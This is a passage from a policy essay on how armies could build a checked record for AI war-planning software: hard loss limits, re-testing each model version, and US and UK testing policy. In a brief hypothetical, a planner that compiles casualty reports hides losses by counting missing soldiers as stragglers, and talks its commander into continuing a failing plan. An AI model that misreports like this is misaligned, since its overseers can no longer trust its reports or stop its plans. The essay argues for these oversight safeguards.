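If the planner does well at this, the army could let it direct small sacrifices before large ones, for the reasons that Sobel's model of the patient adviser suggests. The first sacrifices should be reversible, such as abandoning an empty trench line that the army could retake the next day. But an enemy might send a platoon to occupy an empty trench and would not move his reserve for it, so ten successes would provide little evidence about the bridgehead. They might also teach him to expect a trap. Whether the army can undo a loss also depends partly on the enemy, who may lay mines in the trench overnight.

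Scale AI, a company that sells planning software, suggests another way of starting small in *Agentic Warfare*. It urges the US military to begin with bounded staff tasks and to test them hard, with teams playing the enemy. The testing is a good idea, but the bounded tasks include developing courses of action. The bridgehead plan is a course of action, so limiting a planner to staff work would not limit how many soldiers its plans could lose.

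### A limit that the planner cannot argue with

An army can also reduce how much it needs to trust the planner by setting a loss limit that ends the plan regardless of the planner's output. For the bridgehead, the commander might decide before day 1 that the plan stops if casualties pass 400, or if the enemy reserve has turned back by noon on day 4. In either case, her spare force would go straight to the river.

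To see the effect, suppose that holding the spare force back for the brigade saves 300 lives if the trap works and costs 1,700 if it fails. If *p* is the chance that it works, she should hold the force back only if

$$300p>1700(1-p),\qquad p>0.85$$

This is the 85 per cent that she has been asking for. If a loss limit cuts the cost of failure to 700 lives, the requirement becomes

$$300p>700(1-p),\qquad p>0.70$$

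Her estimate was about 71 per cent after allowing for the chance that the planner would behave differently in war. That was well below the first figure but just above the second. With these invented numbers, a loss limit helps her more than any number of extra exercises could.

A sound sacrifice looks worst shortly before it succeeds, so the limit will sometimes stop a plan that was about to work. If it stopped one sound plan in ten, her chance of success would fall to about 64 per cent, and she should no longer hold the force back. An enemy who learned the limit could also try to trigger it by accepting extra losses to push her casualties past 400 on day 3.

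The limit works only if the planner has no part in applying it. Casualty reports should go directly to the commander's staff, since a planner that compiles them could keep the total low by counting missing soldiers as stragglers. There should also be no debate when the limit is reached, because the planner will by then have a fluent explanation for carrying on. The War College player deferred to Donovan's failing plan after much less persuasion.

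### One version at a time

Most of these tests would take months, and an AI planner may be replaced before they finish. According to Kane and Chaudhry, developers update frontier models, the most capable ones available, every few months. If the new planner had the same name as the old one, an army could easily make the mistake of trusting it on the old one's record.

A version of the planner includes the underlying model, its standing instructions, its maps and data feeds, the software that summarises its earlier work, and the time it has to search, because each of these can change what it recommends. Changing a single algorithm would have made a large difference in the DASH-2 experiment, and extra search time helped KataGo. The third party that stores the advance predictions should therefore store a fingerprint of the whole system with each one, using the same kind of hash. A new record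 begins whenever the fingerprint changes.

Restarting the record when the planner is replaced discards much of the evidence. A perfect record of 60 games put the upper bound on the old planner's failure rate at 4.9 per cent. If its replacement has won all 15 of its games, the bound is 18 per cent. The old games are still some evidence about the new version, because it often shares much of its design and training with the previous one. Counting each old game as half a new one would lower the bound to about 6 per cent, and counting it as a tenth would lower it to about 13 per cent.

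An army could roughly estimate how much to discount the old record by giving both versions the same saved positions and comparing their plans and forecasts. If the new version gives up the same garrisons for the same reasons in 57 of 60 positions, the old record deserves more weight than if it does so in 30. The army would have to keep those positions from the developer, who might otherwise train the new version on them. Even close agreement on familiar positions wouldn't rule out new weaknesses.

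Changes can also be improvements. Anthropic's later models seem to behave better than Mythos 5, so an army that kept an old version because of its long record might be keeping the less trustworthy one. A reasonable compromise is to let the old version direct operations while the new one only records forecasts for the same battles.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs US security agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without federal knowledge and approval. That would prevent a company from updating a system mid-campaign without the government knowing. But the public text does not make approval depend on repeating earlier tests, so after an approved update a commander could still be relying on the previous version's record.

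### Thirty days from release

US policy favours rapid replacement. The Department of War's AI strategy (2026), which Hegseth signed on 9 January, told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries from AI companies so that the military can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. The strategy calls for a schedule that "enables" deployment in that time but doesn't order anyone to switch, so it is slightly weaker than the requirement to adopt new models that Kane and Chaudhry describe. But it makes the ability to deploy within 30 days a primary criterion for buying models, so a company that wanted six months of exercises first would be at a disadvantage.

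Kane and Chaudhry also write that the June presidential memorandum mandates deployment within a month. The memorandum's public text contains no such deadline, although it calls for the most advanced models to be available "without delay" and provides for a classified annex.

Thirty days is enough for thousands of software games, but for at most two games as long as the Air Force's GE 26 wargame, which took two weeks. An army could comply with the strategy by using a new model for drafting and translation immediately and keeping it out of decisions about sacrifices until it has a record. The strategy doesn't appear to forbid this, but it generally discourages such delays. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model doesn't do what its users intend. One of the strategy's projects covers AI agents for everything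 from campaign planning to carrying out strikes.

The strategy also lists testing among the areas where the department must remove obstacles, and it creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Hegseth has said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He has a point about some of them. Kane and Chaudhry, who want much more testing, say many of the old barriers were overdue for removal and a single security approval can take 12 to 18 months. That approval checks whether software endangers the network it runs on, but not whether a planner can foresee an enemy's response.

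### Who would keep the record?

In the United States, the obvious office to keep the record is DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent operational test office. But Kane and Chaudhry report that Hegseth cut its staff roughly in half in May 2025 and allowed seven days for the change. DOT&E has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. The Pentagon's responsible AI office began work on clearer testing this spring and then lost staff. Kane and Chaudhry say that in practice the department relies on AI companies' own benchmarks.

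Congress tried to fill the gap with its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which provided for a protected environment for testing AI, a team drawn from several offices to evaluate models, and a subcommittee to decide who is accountable for overseeing them. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the deadlines for all three had passed by August and none existed. Both argue for more spending on testing, and Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Even so, the Pentagon could easily refute their claim about the deadlines if it were false. An office with half its staff would also struggle to run 60 sealed games for every new version of a planner.

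The June memorandum's 120-day deadline for standard methods of testing AI in national security fell on 3 October. Officials have to publish the methods only "where appropriate", so they may exist in classified form. The memorandum also calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. A range run by people outside the developer's control would be a good place for simulators that no planner has seen.

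Kane and Chaudhry would put part of the work outside the Pentagon, in places such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already run classified evaluations. They want the tests repeated for each new model version. Such centres could keep a planner's record more independently than its developer or the command that wants to use it. The centres would still depend on government funding, so they should be allowed to publish the number of games and failures, or at least report them to Congress, without asking the Pentagon first.

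The argument over the officers' evaluation suggests that it would matter a great deal who controls the record. In a July letter to Tata (Office of Rep. Cisneros, 2026), 15 members of Congress asked who sat on the team designing the evaluation and whether serving generals could reject its criteria. They also noted that Hegseth had removed or blocked 22 officers from promotion to one-star rank in the past year. The designers of a wargame could influence who becomes a general, and whoever designs a planner's tests could similarly influence whether a commander believes the planner on day 4.

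### Rules for weapons and rules for plans

The main US policy on military autonomy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, would not necessarily require any of these tests for a planner. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2025), a vendor's summary, quotes its requirement for rigorous checks of hardware and software and for "realistic" developmental and operational tests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a system whose operation changes, for example through machine learning, must be tested again. Some programmes also need a senior review before development and before use, although the deputy secretary can waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking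 Defense reported.

An AI planner needs repeat testing after a change, but a planner that only recommends a course of action to a human commander is probably not a weapon system under the directive. If it sent orders straight to armed drones, it might become part of one. Oddly, the directive requires realistic tests for a missile that chooses between two tanks but might require none for software that recommends giving up 400 soldiers. Other rules on buying military software may still require some testing. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

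The UK's broader policy, Joint Service Publication 936, deals with dependable AI throughout defence, not just in weapons, so it should cover planning software. It also treats testing as continuing over a system's life, which suits a planner that keeps changing better than a single test before purchase would. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives its standard for human control as "appropriate human oversight". For the bridgehead, that ought to mean that the commander approves the plan on day 1, then has the planner's stored forecast in front of her on day 4 and the authority to stop.

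The United States could close its gap when it updates Directive 3000.09. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by early December. It could still extend the requirement for realistic tests to software that plans operations, and require a new record whenever such software changes.
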